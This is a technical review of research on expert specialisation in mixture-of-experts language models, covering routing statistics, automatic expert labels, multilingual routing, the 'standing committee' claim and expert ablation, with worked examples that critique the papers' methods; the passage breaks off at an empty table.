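*OpenMoE* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models with 32 experts per layer, found little division by subject but a very sharp division by token. The token "ed" went to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led". The tokens most often sent to one expert included "can", "will" and "would", and those most often sent to another included "have", "has" and "had". The developers called this context-independent specialisation and concluded that the router chooses experts based on the token itself, not on higher-level meaning.

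This also explained why Expert 21 seemed to specialise by subject. It received much of the code and mathematics, but the tokens most often routed to it included "=", "and" and the line break, which are common in both.

The developers also found that routing settled early in training. The experts chosen for "ed" and "an" barely changed between copies of the model saved at different points in training, even after the developers cut code from about 52% to 20% of the data and changed the training objective. They suggested that once an expert has learned to handle a token, sending that token to another expert raises the model's error, so training reverses the change. DeepSeek-MoE showed the same routing by token, but Mixtral didn't.

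In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff and colleagues also applied their domain measure to single tokens. They defined vocabulary specialisation as the share of a token's occurrences that the router sends to a given expert. The token can be the one the model is reading or the one it is about to produce. At the end of "The capital of Kazakhstan is", for example, the model is reading "is" and about to produce "Astana". In OLMoE's later layers, routing depended more on the next token than on the current one.

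This makes experts in late layers easy to misread. If the router picks an expert because the hidden state already favours "Astana" as the next word, earlier layers have probably retrieved the fact. An expert that runs whenever the next word is a capital city would seem to store geography, even if it only helped to produce names that other parts of the model had retrieved.

### The same word in different contexts

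More recent work contradicts the claim that context makes no difference. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday text and a programming text. In the first layer, the router picked mostly the same experts for both, but the overlap shrank in later layers. The same happened with a six-token sentence in an everyday and a medical context.

This result is unsurprising because attention adds more of the surrounding text to the hidden state in each layer. The hidden states of the two occurrences of "apple" therefore become less similar, and their routing scores can too.

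Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenMoE routed by token because its training was too short. The choice of layer may also matter. OpenMoE's developers based their charts on the third MoE layer because they saw no significant differences between layers. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) did find such differences, in a model that wrote many programs from the same opening. The study compared the sets of experts picked for different tokens, and measured the overlap between two sets as the number of experts they shared divided by the total number of distinct experts in them. Two sets of eight experts that share three, for example, have an overlap of 3/13, or 0.23. The overlap was about 0.09 in the first layer and 0.223 in layer 14, where it was 14 times the chance level. Different words can evidently use some of the same experts because they occur in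 the same context.

Olson and colleagues concluded that experts in DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, also specialise by "thought process", a grouping that depends on neither word nor subject. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each hidden state as a short list of active features. The feature most active on "Wait" also responded to "bet", "probably" and "attempt", all in passages where the model seemed unsure of its approach. The router sent most of these tokens to a small set of experts. However, this evidence comes from a few features chosen by hand.

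### Labelling experts automatically

Routing by word describes the first layers fairly well, but not the deeper ones. Herbst and colleagues propose that each expert performs a narrow operation, such as closing a bracket in LaTeX, the typesetting language of most mathematics papers. The operation may occur in only one subject, but the expert doesn't represent the whole subject. They found that neurons in experts respond to fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in dense models, and reasoned that one sentence might be enough to describe an entire expert. They tried this on about a thousand experts in OLMoE, Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B.

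They first ran each model on 2 million tokens of varied text, cut into snippets of 32 tokens. For each expert $E_i$, a snippet $s$ received the score

$$\text{score}(s, E_i) = \max_{x \in s}\; g_i(x)\,\|E_i(x)\|,$$

the router's weight multiplied by the length of the expert's output vector, at whichever token makes this largest. In the earlier example of an expert with a high weight but almost no output, that expert scores only 0.016 and the other scores 0.85. The score therefore picks out the text on which an expert changes the hidden state most.

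Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview then wrote a label of 3 to 12 words for each expert, based on 20 of the expert's 40 highest-scoring snippets, the tokens the expert had run on, and the words its output had promoted. In a separate step, the same model judged whether the label fitted each of 20 new snippets. Ten were top snippets for that expert, and the rest were top snippets for other experts in the same layer.

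Herbst and colleagues summarised the judgements with an F1 score, $2pr/(p+r)$, where $p$ is the share of accepted snippets that really belonged to the expert and $r$ is the share of the expert's snippets that the scorer accepted. A scorer that accepted everything would get 0.67. Most labels scored above 0.8, and those for Qwen3, which has the sparsest routing of the three models, often scored above 0.9.

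Three experts in OLMoE show what the labels are like:

- **Closing brackets.** An expert in the last layer runs on dense LaTeX formulas and promotes the closing braces that complete them. Its label scored a perfect 1.0.
- **Role-playing games.** An expert in layer 14 runs mostly on ordinary connecting words such as "and" and "of" in texts about games, and promotes terms such as "raid", "spell" and "dungeon". Its label scored 0.82.
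- **Fragments of names.** Gemini labelled an expert in layer 9 "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", and the label scored 0.88. On closer study, Herbst and colleagues concluded that the expert responds to letter patterns such as "iy", "az" and "awa" and promotes similar-looking fragments.

The last of these shows that a label can score well and still misdescribe what the expert does. A reader might expect this expert to hold facts about African and Asian places, but it seems to handle mainly spelling.

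A narrow operation can also include facts. The games expert, for example, helps complete the abbreviation "DR" as "Damage Reduction", which requires knowing what the letters stand for. Disabling one expert could therefore still be a useful way to remove a narrow topic. The account mainly rules out removing a subject as broad as biology this way.

### How much of an expert's work a label covers

The labels are based on 40 snippets per expert out of roughly 62,500, all chosen because the expert's output was unusually strong. They may therefore miss other things an expert does when its output is weaker.

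Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, applied the labelling method to OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b and scored the labels on a harder test. The scorer had to tell 15 snippets on which the expert ran from 85 on which it didn't, and the 15 were no longer limited to the expert's strongest moments. It accepted a snippet only if the context fit the label as well as the word. Average F1 was 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE, compared with 0.26 for accepting every snippet. For OLMoE, a list of the 100 tokens that most often went to each expert scored higher than the labels, at 0.34.

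Herbst and colleagues tested whether a label fits an expert's strongest contributions, while Lasy and colleagues tested whether it predicts when the router will pick the expert, including for tokens where the expert may add almost nothing. The lower scores in the second test therefore don't refute the labels, but they show that a label poorly describes the full set of tokens an expert processes.

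Lasy and colleagues believe that most experts combine several unrelated specialities. One expert, for example, ran on C and C++ preprocessor directives and also on herbs and spices. For each expert, they took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted its use, and sorted the descriptions of all such features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert covered one subject, they argued, its 20 features should fall into a single group. Random features would cover about 16.6 groups, while the experts' features covered an average of 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

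Expecting a subject's features to fall into a single group is probably too strict, since features for anatomy, drugs and hospital administration could easily fall into three. The chance figure also assumes groups of equal size, and would be lower if they were unequal. Even so, 11 groups out of a possible 20 is far from one coherent subject.

They explain this by applying the idea of superposition to whole experts. Preprocessor directives and spices almost never occur together, so one expert can handle both without confusing them. Related features often occur together and would interfere if they shared an expert. On this reasoning, avoiding interference favours putting unrelated material in the same expert, which is the opposite of what we would expect if experts specialised by subject.

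### Promoting the expected word

Herbst and colleagues tested whether an expert affects the model's output in the way its label suggests. Each test case has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. They chose 10 random experts from each of three OLMoE layers (4, 9 and 14) and had Gemini write 20 test cases per expert based on its label, for a total of 600.

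They ranked the experts in a layer by direct logit attribution, which measures how much the vector that an expert adds to the residual stream raises the target word's final score by itself. In most cases, the labelled expert was the largest contributor in its layer or among the top eight. On control prompts, which were written for other experts in the same layer, the router didn't pick the labelled expert at all in 80% of cases.

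Both figures need comparing with chance. OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer for each token, so any expert that runs and raises the target's score even slightly is in the top eight, and only ranking first is much evidence of its importance. If the router picked experts at random, each would be absent for 87.5% of tokens, so an absence rate of 80% on control prompts isn't unusually high. The router's consistent choice of the labelled experts on their own prompts is better evidence, because chance would select each expert only 12.5% of the time. The labels evidently predict some of the situations in which an expert runs.

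Attribution can't show that the expert is necessary. Suppose "room" has a final score of 12, including 2 from the expert, and the next-best word has 8. Without the expert, "room" would still win by 10 to 8. The method also leaves out indirect effects. An expert might add nothing directly to the score for "room" but supply information that a later layer needs to produce the word. Direct attribution would give that expert no credit, although disabling it could change the answer.

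### Measuring how narrow an expert is

Labels depend on the judgement of a language model, so Herbst and colleagues also devised a numerical score. They grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of related tokens, using between 10 and 5,000 clusters. One of the 5,000 contains "bee", "Bees" and "Honey". Let $P(c)$ be the share of an expert's tokens that fall in cluster $c$, let $Q(c)$ be the average share across the layer's experts, and let $M = (P + Q)/2$. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between $P$ and $Q$,

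$$S = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)},$$

which is 0 if the expert matches the average and 1 if the two have no cluster in common. They calculated it once for the tokens that the router sends to an expert and once for the tokens that the expert's output promotes.

In a hypothetical example with four clusters (brackets, other punctuation, names and verbs), the average expert promotes each cluster 25% of the time, and one expert promotes only brackets and names, half the time each. Then $M = (0.375, 0.125, 0.375, 0.125)$ and the score is 0.31. Merging the four clusters into two, punctuation and words, gives both the expert and the average a 50–50 split, so the score drops to 0.

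In OLMoE's late layers, the scores for promoted tokens were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues took this as evidence that experts perform narrow operations. They argued that an expert for a broad subject should already stand out with 10 clusters, whereas an expert for closing brackets stands out only once the clusters separate brackets from similar tokens.

But part of the increase comes from the measure itself and was to be expected whatever the experts did. Splitting a cluster can raise the score but never lower it, because merging clusters only hides differences between them. This holds only approximately here, since the 10 clusters are not exact unions of the 5,000.

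Herbst and colleagues subtract a random baseline, the score of a simulated expert that draws the same number of tokens from the layer's average. This corrects for sampling error. With 10,000 tokens and clusters of equal size, chance alone produces a score below 0.001 for 10 clusters but roughly 0.1 for 5,000. The baseline doesn't correct for the effect of splitting, which doesn't depend on sample size. The worked example uses exact proportions, so it has no sampling error, but its score still rises from 0 to 0.31. Another useful control would be to shuffle tokens among the 5,000 clusters while keeping the cluster sizes the same. If the scores hardly fell, they would reflect a preference for a few individual tokens more than for groups of related ones.

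The bracket expert's low score with 10 clusters is also slightly awkward for the idea that each expert has one job. It scores 0.049, whereas an expert that promoted tokens from only one cluster would score 0.76 if the 10 clusters were equally common. Perhaps the whole layer favours the same broad cluster, or perhaps the expert's promoted tokens are scattered across several. The imaginary expert for brackets and names, which has two unrelated specialities, also scores high with fine clusters and zero with coarse ones. So the pattern fits Lasy and colleagues' account about as well as it fits one operation per expert.

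Comparing experts at the same number of clusters avoids the splitting problem.

| OLMoE expert | Tokens received, 10 clusters | Tokens received, 5,000 clusters | Tokens promoted, 10 clusters | Tokens promoted, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Fragments of names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

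The first two experts receive a fairly ordinary mix of tokens but promote an unusual mix, while the name expert does the reverse. The games expert has the most distinctive output of the three, but its routing counts would not show this.

### The same sentences in different languages

Translating a sentence keeps its facts but changes nearly all its words, so comparing translations is a cleaner test of routing by word. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, compared English sentences with their translations into 12 languages. They tested OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE. For each sentence, they averaged the router's weights over all tokens, then measured how far the two languages' averages diverged in each layer.

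Routing differed most between languages in the first and last layers and least in the middle, where the same experts tended to process several languages. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3. In OLMoE, which was trained almost entirely on English, it appeared for French and Chinese but not for most of the other languages. When a model handled a language poorly, as with Bambara, a West African language, routing stayed far from the English pattern in every layer. Models did better on a reading test about the same passages in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to that of English.

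Routing by token can't explain the middle layers, where a sentence and its Chinese translation go to similar experts despite having almost no tokens in common. It fits the first and last layers much better, because those layers read or produce the words of a particular language. The middle layers might not route by facts either, since a sentence and its translation also share a topic, a tone and much of their logical structure.

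Bandarkar and colleagues then looked for experts that ran much more often on maths or medical text than on general text, and for others that ran much more often on other languages than on English. With a threshold of 30 percentage points, no expert in any of the four models was in both groups. They read this as a clean separation between language and task, but the threshold leaves few experts to compare. In Qwen3's middle layers, only 22 of 3,584 experts counted as maths experts. If 100 of the 3,584 had been language experts, an average of only about 0.6 experts would have been in both groups by chance, so finding none is weak evidence by itself.

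Their interventions give better support. They raised the routing scores of the maths experts in the middle layers while the models solved word problems in other languages. Average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3, from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9% to 71.5% in gpt-oss-20b. The same change just outside these layers made the models worse. Accuracy in English fell a little in all three models, perhaps because they already used these experts as much as was helpful.

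The gains are small, and Bandarkar and colleagues tuned the settings for each model. Still, experts they identified from English text alone helped with problems in Swahili and Russian, so the help can't depend on English words. It could depend on the form of the task. They found the maths experts by comparing school word problems with general prose, and that comparison would also select an expert that sets out calculations step by step in any language, even if it held little mathematical knowledge.

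## The case that experts mostly share the work

The experts that helped with maths problems in English also helped in Swahili and Russian. Some researchers argue that largely the same few experts in each layer do most of the processing, whether the text is about chemistry or law. Others argue from the router's arithmetic that routing follows the layout of the hidden states, which need not match any human list of subjects. If either group is right, we should expect few experts whose removal would also remove the model's knowledge of a subject.

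### Finding a standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, sorted MMLU's 57 exam subjects into nine domains, such as chemistry, biology and medicine, humanities, and business and law. Using a method they named CommitteeAudit, they ran OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on the questions and looked for experts that ranked highly in every domain.

For each layer, they calculated an expert's average routing weight in each domain,

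$$c_{i,\tau} = \text{average of } g_i(x) \text{ over the prompts in domain } \tau,$$

where $g_i$ comes from a softmax over all the experts, including those that don't run. Unless they stated otherwise, they read the weights at the last token of each prompt. They then ranked the experts within each domain. An expert became a candidate if it was in the top $k$ in more than 80% of domains, where $k$ is the number of experts the model runs per token. With nine domains, that means at least eight.

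The standing committee consists of the candidates that no other candidate beats on both average rank and steadiness of rank. Suppose one candidate has an average rank of 1.5 with a variance of 2, a second has an average rank of 3 with a variance of 0.5, and a third has an average rank of 4 with a variance of 1. The first has the best average rank and the second has the steadiest rank, so both are on the committee. The third is not, because the second beats it on both measures.

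This rule can understate how much the domains share. In layer 3 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which runs six routed experts per token, all nine domains had the same top six experts, but only four of them qualified for the committee.

| Model | Routed experts picked | Committee size | Committee's share of routing weight | Median share | Layers where the share exceeds half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% | 28% | 0 of 16 |
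| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% | 42% | 10 of 26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% | 40% | 5 of 48 |

The last two columns are calculated from the layer-by-layer results. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the four committee members received 70.5% of the weight, averaging about 36 times as much as the other 60 routed experts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two shared experts in each layer, which its developers added partly so that the routed experts could specialise.

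Wang, Xu and colleagues claim in their abstract that the committee "consistently captures the majority of routing mass", but it does so in only 15 of the 90 layers, and in no layer of OLMoE.

### The last token of an exam question

These shares may also not describe how the models handle text in general. Wang, Xu and colleagues measured inequality between experts with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all experts have the same average weight and approaches 1 if a single expert has all of it. If a layer split its weight equally between 8 of 64 experts, the coefficient would be $1 - 8/64 = 0.875$, which is roughly what we'd expect from a single token in OLMoE. The average over all nine domains was 0.896.

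The other two models give the same result. The measured values were 0.921 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.947 in Qwen3, and an equal split between the experts that run for one token would give 0.906 and 0.938. So averaging over thousands of questions spread the weight hardly any further than one token would. That is very odd, because the developers of these models used load balancing to keep all the experts in use.

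The most likely explanation for the high overlap is the choice of token. Exam prompts often end with the same word or two in every subject, such as "Answer:", and the model then has to produce a letter from A to D. If these prompts did, the audit mostly compared nine sets of routing decisions for the same word, made just before the same kind of output. High overlap at that position would be weak evidence about which experts processed words like "mitochondria" or "tort" earlier in the question.

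A second test, on 1,000 web texts in ten languages, partly addresses this worry. Wang, Xu and colleagues sorted the texts into four groups by language. In the 14 layers they reported, DeepSeek-V2-Lite still had committees of one to four experts, which held between 12% and 66% of the weight. So small dominant groups can form even when the text isn't in an exam format.

But the committees for exam questions and web text were made up of mostly different experts. In those 14 layers, only 8 of the 32 members of the exam-question committees were also on the web-text committee in the same layer. About one would overlap by chance, so there is some continuity. Still, a core that handled syntax and reasoning for every kind of text should have kept more than a quarter of its members from one kind of text to the other.

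The committee also changes with the number of experts used per token. When Wang, Xu and colleagues made OLMoE use six experts instead of eight, 39% of the original members remained. With four experts, 17% remained, and with 12 or 16, fewer than 30% did. Some of this instability may come from running the model in a way it wasn't trained for.

### What the remaining experts do

Wang, Xu and colleagues do find differences between experts. For OLMoE and Qwen3, they listed the tokens that repeatedly went to the same committee expert in at least three domains. These included "Which", "What", "Suppose" and the question mark, as well as common words such as "the" and "in". Chemical symbols, biomedical identifiers and financial jargon went to many different experts depending on context. They concluded that the committee handles reasoning structure and syntax, while "peripheral experts handle domain-specific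 knowledge".

The three-domain requirement partly guarantees this outcome. "The" occurs in every domain and can easily meet it, but a chemical symbol that occurs only in chemistry questions can't, even if the router always sends it to the same expert. So the list can't show whether specialised terms are scattered at random or each have their own expert. The routing of "Suppose" to a particular expert is also only weak evidence that this expert controls reasoning.

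If their conclusion is right, though, it leaves room for isolated knowledge. A model could do its general processing in the committee and keep virology in a few peripheral experts, and someone could then remove the virology without touching the committee. Average weights would not reveal those experts. An expert with 20% of the weight on one question in a hundred, and none on the rest, has an average of 0.2%, even if that one question can't be answered without it. (Disabling committee experts does great damage, but that shows the committee is necessary, not that the other experts hold nothing.)

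### One expert in place of six

In *MoE Lens*, first presented in 2025, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) make a different claim about concentration. They studied DeepSeekMoE, which runs two shared experts and six of 64 routed experts in each layer for every token. They asked how much of a layer's output would remain if only the routed expert with the highest weight ran.

Researchers added one routed expert's output to the residual stream and compared the resulting hidden state with the one produced by all six routed experts together. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was as high as 0.95 in some layers. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by only 5% when they used one routed expert instead of six.

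The cosine figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because both hidden states contain the same residual stream. Suppose the stream entering the experts is $(10, 0)$, the six experts together add $(1, 2)$, and the top expert alone adds $(0.5, -1)$. The resulting hidden states, $(11, 2)$ and $(10.5, -1)$, have a cosine similarity of 0.96, even though the top expert moves the second number in the opposite direction from all six together. Running no routed expert would leave $(10, 0)$, whose similarity to the six-expert state is 0.98. Without that baseline, we can't tell from a similarity of 0.95 whether the top expert made most of the change or all the experts together changed little.

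The perplexity result doesn't have this problem, but it is about a single token at a time, and the top expert can change from token to token. If one expert handled a token about enzymes almost alone and another did the same for a token about contracts, knowledge would be easier to isolate than if each token needed six experts. So *MoE Lens* is better evidence that one expert dominates on each token than that different subjects share experts. Chaudhari and colleagues also found that a few experts ran far more often than average on particular kinds of text, while most showed little preference.

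Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, tested directly whether the other experts matter. They kept the router's choices fixed, added the chosen experts one at a time in order of their scores, and measured the change in prediction error. The added expert improved prediction in 24 of 39 cases across OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE, and the other 15 results were inconclusive. In DeepSeek-MoE, which has the design that Chaudhari and colleagues studied, only 4 of 15 added experts clearly helped, compared with 17 of 21 in OLMoE. Those 4 all had relatively high scores. The *MoE Lens* result may therefore not carry over to other models.

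The benefit of each added expert shrinks quickly. In OLMoE's last layer, the second expert reduced the error by 0.091 and the eighth by 0.003. But replacing all seven lower-ranked experts in that layer did more damage than replacing the top expert alone.

Tian and colleagues also asked whether experts receive different kinds of hidden state. For each expert, they found the 128 directions that best described the hidden states it received. In six models, these directions differed between experts about as much as they varied among the inputs of a single expert, so the experts don't receive separate kinds of hidden state. But in all 18 layers tested, the experts that the router chose fitted a token's hidden state better than equally used alternatives did. The unexplained part of the hidden state was typically 28% larger with the alternatives. Experts can evidently work on similar inputs without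 being copies of each other, so overlap in their inputs doesn't prove that they hold the same knowledge.

### Why similar hidden states get similar routing

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a more general argument in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. Because a router multiplies every hidden state by the same matrix $P$, two nearly identical hidden states get nearly identical scores. Their Proposition 1 makes this precise. For the hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$ of two tokens,

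$$\|Ph_i - Ph_j\| \;\le\; \|P\Pi_r\|\,\|\Pi_r(h_i - h_j)\| \;+\; \|P(I-\Pi_r)(h_i - h_j)\|.$$

The left side is the distance between the two tokens' lists of expert scores. On the right, $\Pi_r$ keeps the part of a vector that lies along the $r$ directions in which hidden states vary most, and $I - \Pi_r$ keeps the rest. The norm $\|P\Pi_r\|$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector lying in those directions.

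The proof splits the difference $h_i - h_j$ into a part along the main directions and a remainder. Because the router is linear, the difference in scores splits the same way. The length of the score difference is at most the sum of the lengths of its two parts, and the length of the first part is at most the stretching factor times the distance it acts on. When the main directions capture nearly all the variation, the remainder's contribution is small and can be ignored.

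Suppose the stretching factor is 2, the last term is negligible, and two tokens' hidden states are 0.1 apart. The tokens' scores can then differ by at most 0.2 in total. If the first token's scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the router picks two experts, it must pick the same two for the second token, since a change that small can't close the gap between 1 and 0.

A router can separate biology from law only if their hidden states already differ in a direction that affects its scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick therefore describe specialisation as a property of the hidden states, not of the routing architecture. They think this also explains the standing committee, whose experts may simply respond to what the prompts have in common, such as syntax.

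They tested the proposition on the middle layer of five models, comparing every pair of tokens in 16 passages of web text. Tokens with similar hidden states always had similar scores. When the hidden states were far apart, the scores were sometimes similar and sometimes not, so the points on the charts formed a triangle.

That triangle contradicts half of a claim in their abstract, that hidden-state similarity is "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use. If similarity were necessary, two tokens could use the same experts only if their hidden states were similar, and the charts show many exceptions. Exceptions are unavoidable because of the router's matrix. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it turns 2,048 numbers into 128 scores, so a hidden state can change in at least 1,920 independent directions without affecting any score. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick acknowledge that different hidden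 states can activate similar experts.

Two subjects can share an expert even if their hidden states are quite different. Disabling that expert to remove knowledge of one subject could then damage knowledge of both.

Similar hidden states guarantee similar scores but not the same choice of experts, because a tiny change can reverse the order of two nearly tied experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick removed the 848 least important of 2,048 directions from the hidden states of 50,000 tokens of mathematical text. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. The lower-ranked choices depend on finer details of the hidden state, which could include the exact topic.

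### An explanation is not a refutation

Experts can still specialise even if their specialisation originates in the hidden states. If attention and earlier layers put biology and law in different regions of the hidden-state space, a linear router can send them to different experts, which will then learn from different text. It makes no difference to someone trying to remove the model's knowledge of biology whether the router or an earlier layer first separated the two subjects.

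Another test by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick does support specialisation at this broad level. They took 100 passages of general web text and 100 of mathematical text, then compared pairs of passages by average hidden state and by how often each expert ran. Pairs with similar hidden states used similar experts in all five models. A web passage and a maths passage generally had less similar hidden states than two passages from the same source. Wang and colleagues offer these two findings as a simple explanation for the specialists that others had found.

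Shuffling or reversing the tokens in a passage lowered the router's confidence in its choices, which suggests that training had aligned the router with patterns in ordinary text.

Their stronger objection is that the resulting divisions don't match what people would expect. They took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition held in February 2025, passed them through three MoE models, and recorded the routing. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the routing decisions. They then compared pairs of sets by dividing the number of experts in both by the number in either.

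When different models solved the same problem, the routing of their solutions overlapped by only about 60%. The overlap was just as high when one model solved different problems, and considerably higher when one model solved the same problem repeatedly. Routing therefore depended about as much on which model wrote the solution as on which problem it solved. A model's habits of phrasing and layout could easily cause this, since every token counts equally and most tokens are not part of the key mathematical step.

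The 60% figure is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the sets. If each contained three-quarters of a layer's experts, two sets chosen at random would overlap by 60%. The comparison between the groups doesn't depend on that baseline, but it involves only competition maths. Algebra and geometry problems may draw on much of the same knowledge, and the experiment doesn't show how much maths and law would overlap.

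### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Most routing studies use short texts that the model did not write. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also tracked the routing while a model wrote its own answer. They gave Ling-mini, a model trained to follow instructions, pairs of requests that differed in one respect. One pair asked for different concepts in the same style, another asked for the same concept in plain or mathematical language, and a third asked the model to solve competition problems in different languages.

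While the model read the prompts, it used nearly identical experts for the two prompts in each pair. Once it started writing, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the similarity of the prompts did not predict which. Some of the initial overlap was expected, because prompts that differ in only one respect probably share many words. Even so, the result is a problem for any attempt to identify subject experts from prompts alone, and CommitteeAudit uses only the end of the prompt. An expert that supplies facts during a long explanation might hardly run before the explanation begins.

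The most extreme case was gpt-oss-20b. In its last layers, a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, activated almost exactly the same experts as a Wikipedia passage about the history of Wimbledon. The researchers then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing those that ran most often on one handwritten paragraph. Prediction error on prompts about four different topics rose by less than 10%.

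As the model worked on its answer, the experts it used for the exam question no longer resembled those used for the Wimbledon passage, and removing the 20 less-used experts now raised the error substantially. Someone who looked only at prompts would have dismissed experts that the model needed for its answers.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect the cause is how gpt-oss-20b begins its answers, with a fixed format followed by words such as "We need to". If so, the last layers are already preparing the same opening for every prompt. Consistent with this, the effect weakened when they removed the formatting that marks the text as a user's request, and they found no comparable effect in a version of ERNIE-4.5 that doesn't write out its reasoning first.

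The late layers are also a poor place to look for knowledge in a prompt. In the final layer, what the experts add at an early prompt token cannot affect the answer, because no later layer can pass it on to the positions where the model writes. Even if routing is identical there, it could be quite different in the middle layers, where the model could still pass on facts about Wimbledon to the answer.

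From these results, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that understanding expert specialisation is at least as hard as understanding hidden states, which is still an unsolved problem. Lasy and colleagues made partial progress by using sparse-autoencoder features of the hidden state to predict which experts gpt-oss-20b would pick, with an average F1 of 0.73. They also wrote descriptions that combined several features for each expert. On the snippet test described earlier, these descriptions scored 0.60 for OLMoE and 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for gpt-oss-20b descriptions based on the tokens an expert receives. So an expert's use can be at least partly described, though usually only as a list of unrelated features.

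## What a model loses when experts are switched off

Ablation means disabling a component and measuring what gets worse. It is a more direct test of what a model loses without an expert than routing data, which only show when the router picks that expert. Researchers also use ablation to study individual facts and single neurons, but disabling whole experts comes closest to testing whether knowledge is separated by expert.

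### Silencing an expert or replacing it

The result depends on how the experimenter disables the expert. In the earlier example, the layer normally outputs $0.73\,E_1(x) + 0.27\,E_2(x)$. Silencing expert 1 (setting its output to zero) leaves $0.27\,E_2(x)$. Barring expert 1 from selection brings in expert 3, and the layer outputs $0.73\,E_2(x) + 0.27\,E_3(x)$.

These methods can give opposite results. Suppose the first three experts are exact copies, so each returns the same vector $v$ and the layer normally outputs $v$. Silencing expert 1 cuts the output to $0.27v$, which could do a lot of damage, while barring it changes nothing. So silencing can make a redundant expert look necessary.

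Barring has a different weakness, because the replacement may do harm of its own. The layer's output changes by

$$0.73\,E_1(x) - 0.46\,E_2(x) - 0.27\,E_3(x),$$

so any damage combines the loss of expert 1, the extra weight on expert 2 and the arrival of expert 3, which the router would not normally have used here. Silencing measures how much the model relies on an expert's output as things stand. Barring measures how well the remaining experts can fill in, which is closer to what happens when someone deletes an expert for good.

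### Whether routing statistics predict the damage

Engineers who want a smaller MoE model often rank its experts by some statistic, such as how often each one runs, and delete the lowest-ranked ones. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether such rankings predict which experts matter for a given token. They ranked the experts in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite by four statistics: how often an expert runs, its average routing weight when it runs, the size of its activations, and how much those activations vary.

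For each statistic, they took five layers per model and 200 token positions per layer from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At each position, they silenced the running expert that ranked highest and measured the rise in loss,

$$\Delta L = \log p(\text{next token, expert running}) - \log p(\text{next token, expert silenced}).$$

For example, if the probability of the correct token falls from 0.50 to 0.40, the loss rises by $\ln(0.50/0.40) = 0.22$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. They then repeated the measurement with the lowest-ranked running expert. If the statistic is a good guide, the first rise should usually be larger than the second.

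The higher-ranked expert rarely mattered much more than the other. Engmann and colleagues report Cohen's $d$, which is the average difference between the two rises divided by the standard deviation of the differences. All 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model had a $d$ below 0.23, and none passed both of the significance tests they required. If the differences followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.2 would mean that the higher-ranked expert mattered more at about 58% of positions, only a little above the 50% expected by chance.

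Of the 60 differences, 44 point in the expected direction, including 14 of the 15 for activation size. The combinations aren't fully independent, but this looks more like a weak relationship than none. Engmann and colleagues argue instead that the signs are inconsistent, as they would be if there were no effect.

To check that the method could detect a real effect, they also ranked the experts by their routing weight on the token in question. This gave one clear result, a $d$ of 0.231 in OLMoE's last layer. However, they overstate the contrast with the other statistics. One of those reached 0.222 in Qwen's last layer, and they discounted it because their second test, which uses ranks, gave a p-value of 0.036. The routing-weight result also misses the corrected threshold of 0.01 on that test, with a p-value of 0.019.

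Routing weight predicts how far an expert moves the hidden state. Across the 60 routed experts in Qwen's tested layers, the correlation was between 0.56 and 0.74. But the size of that movement was only loosely related to the expert's effect on the model's output scores, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.39 from layer 6 onwards and no clear relationship in the first layer. An expert can therefore move the hidden state a long way without changing the prediction much.

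These comparisons are all between experts already running on the same token. They don't show whether a model needs an expert that runs mostly on biology text to handle biology, and they don't test exclusivity, because the audit didn't divide the text by subject.

### Silencing seven of eight experts

In a second experiment on OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues switched off several of a layer's eight active experts at once, starting with the one with the highest routing weight. They measured the average rise in loss, in nats, at 500 positions in WikiText-2.

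| Layer | 1 expert silenced | 2 silenced | 4 silenced | 7 silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
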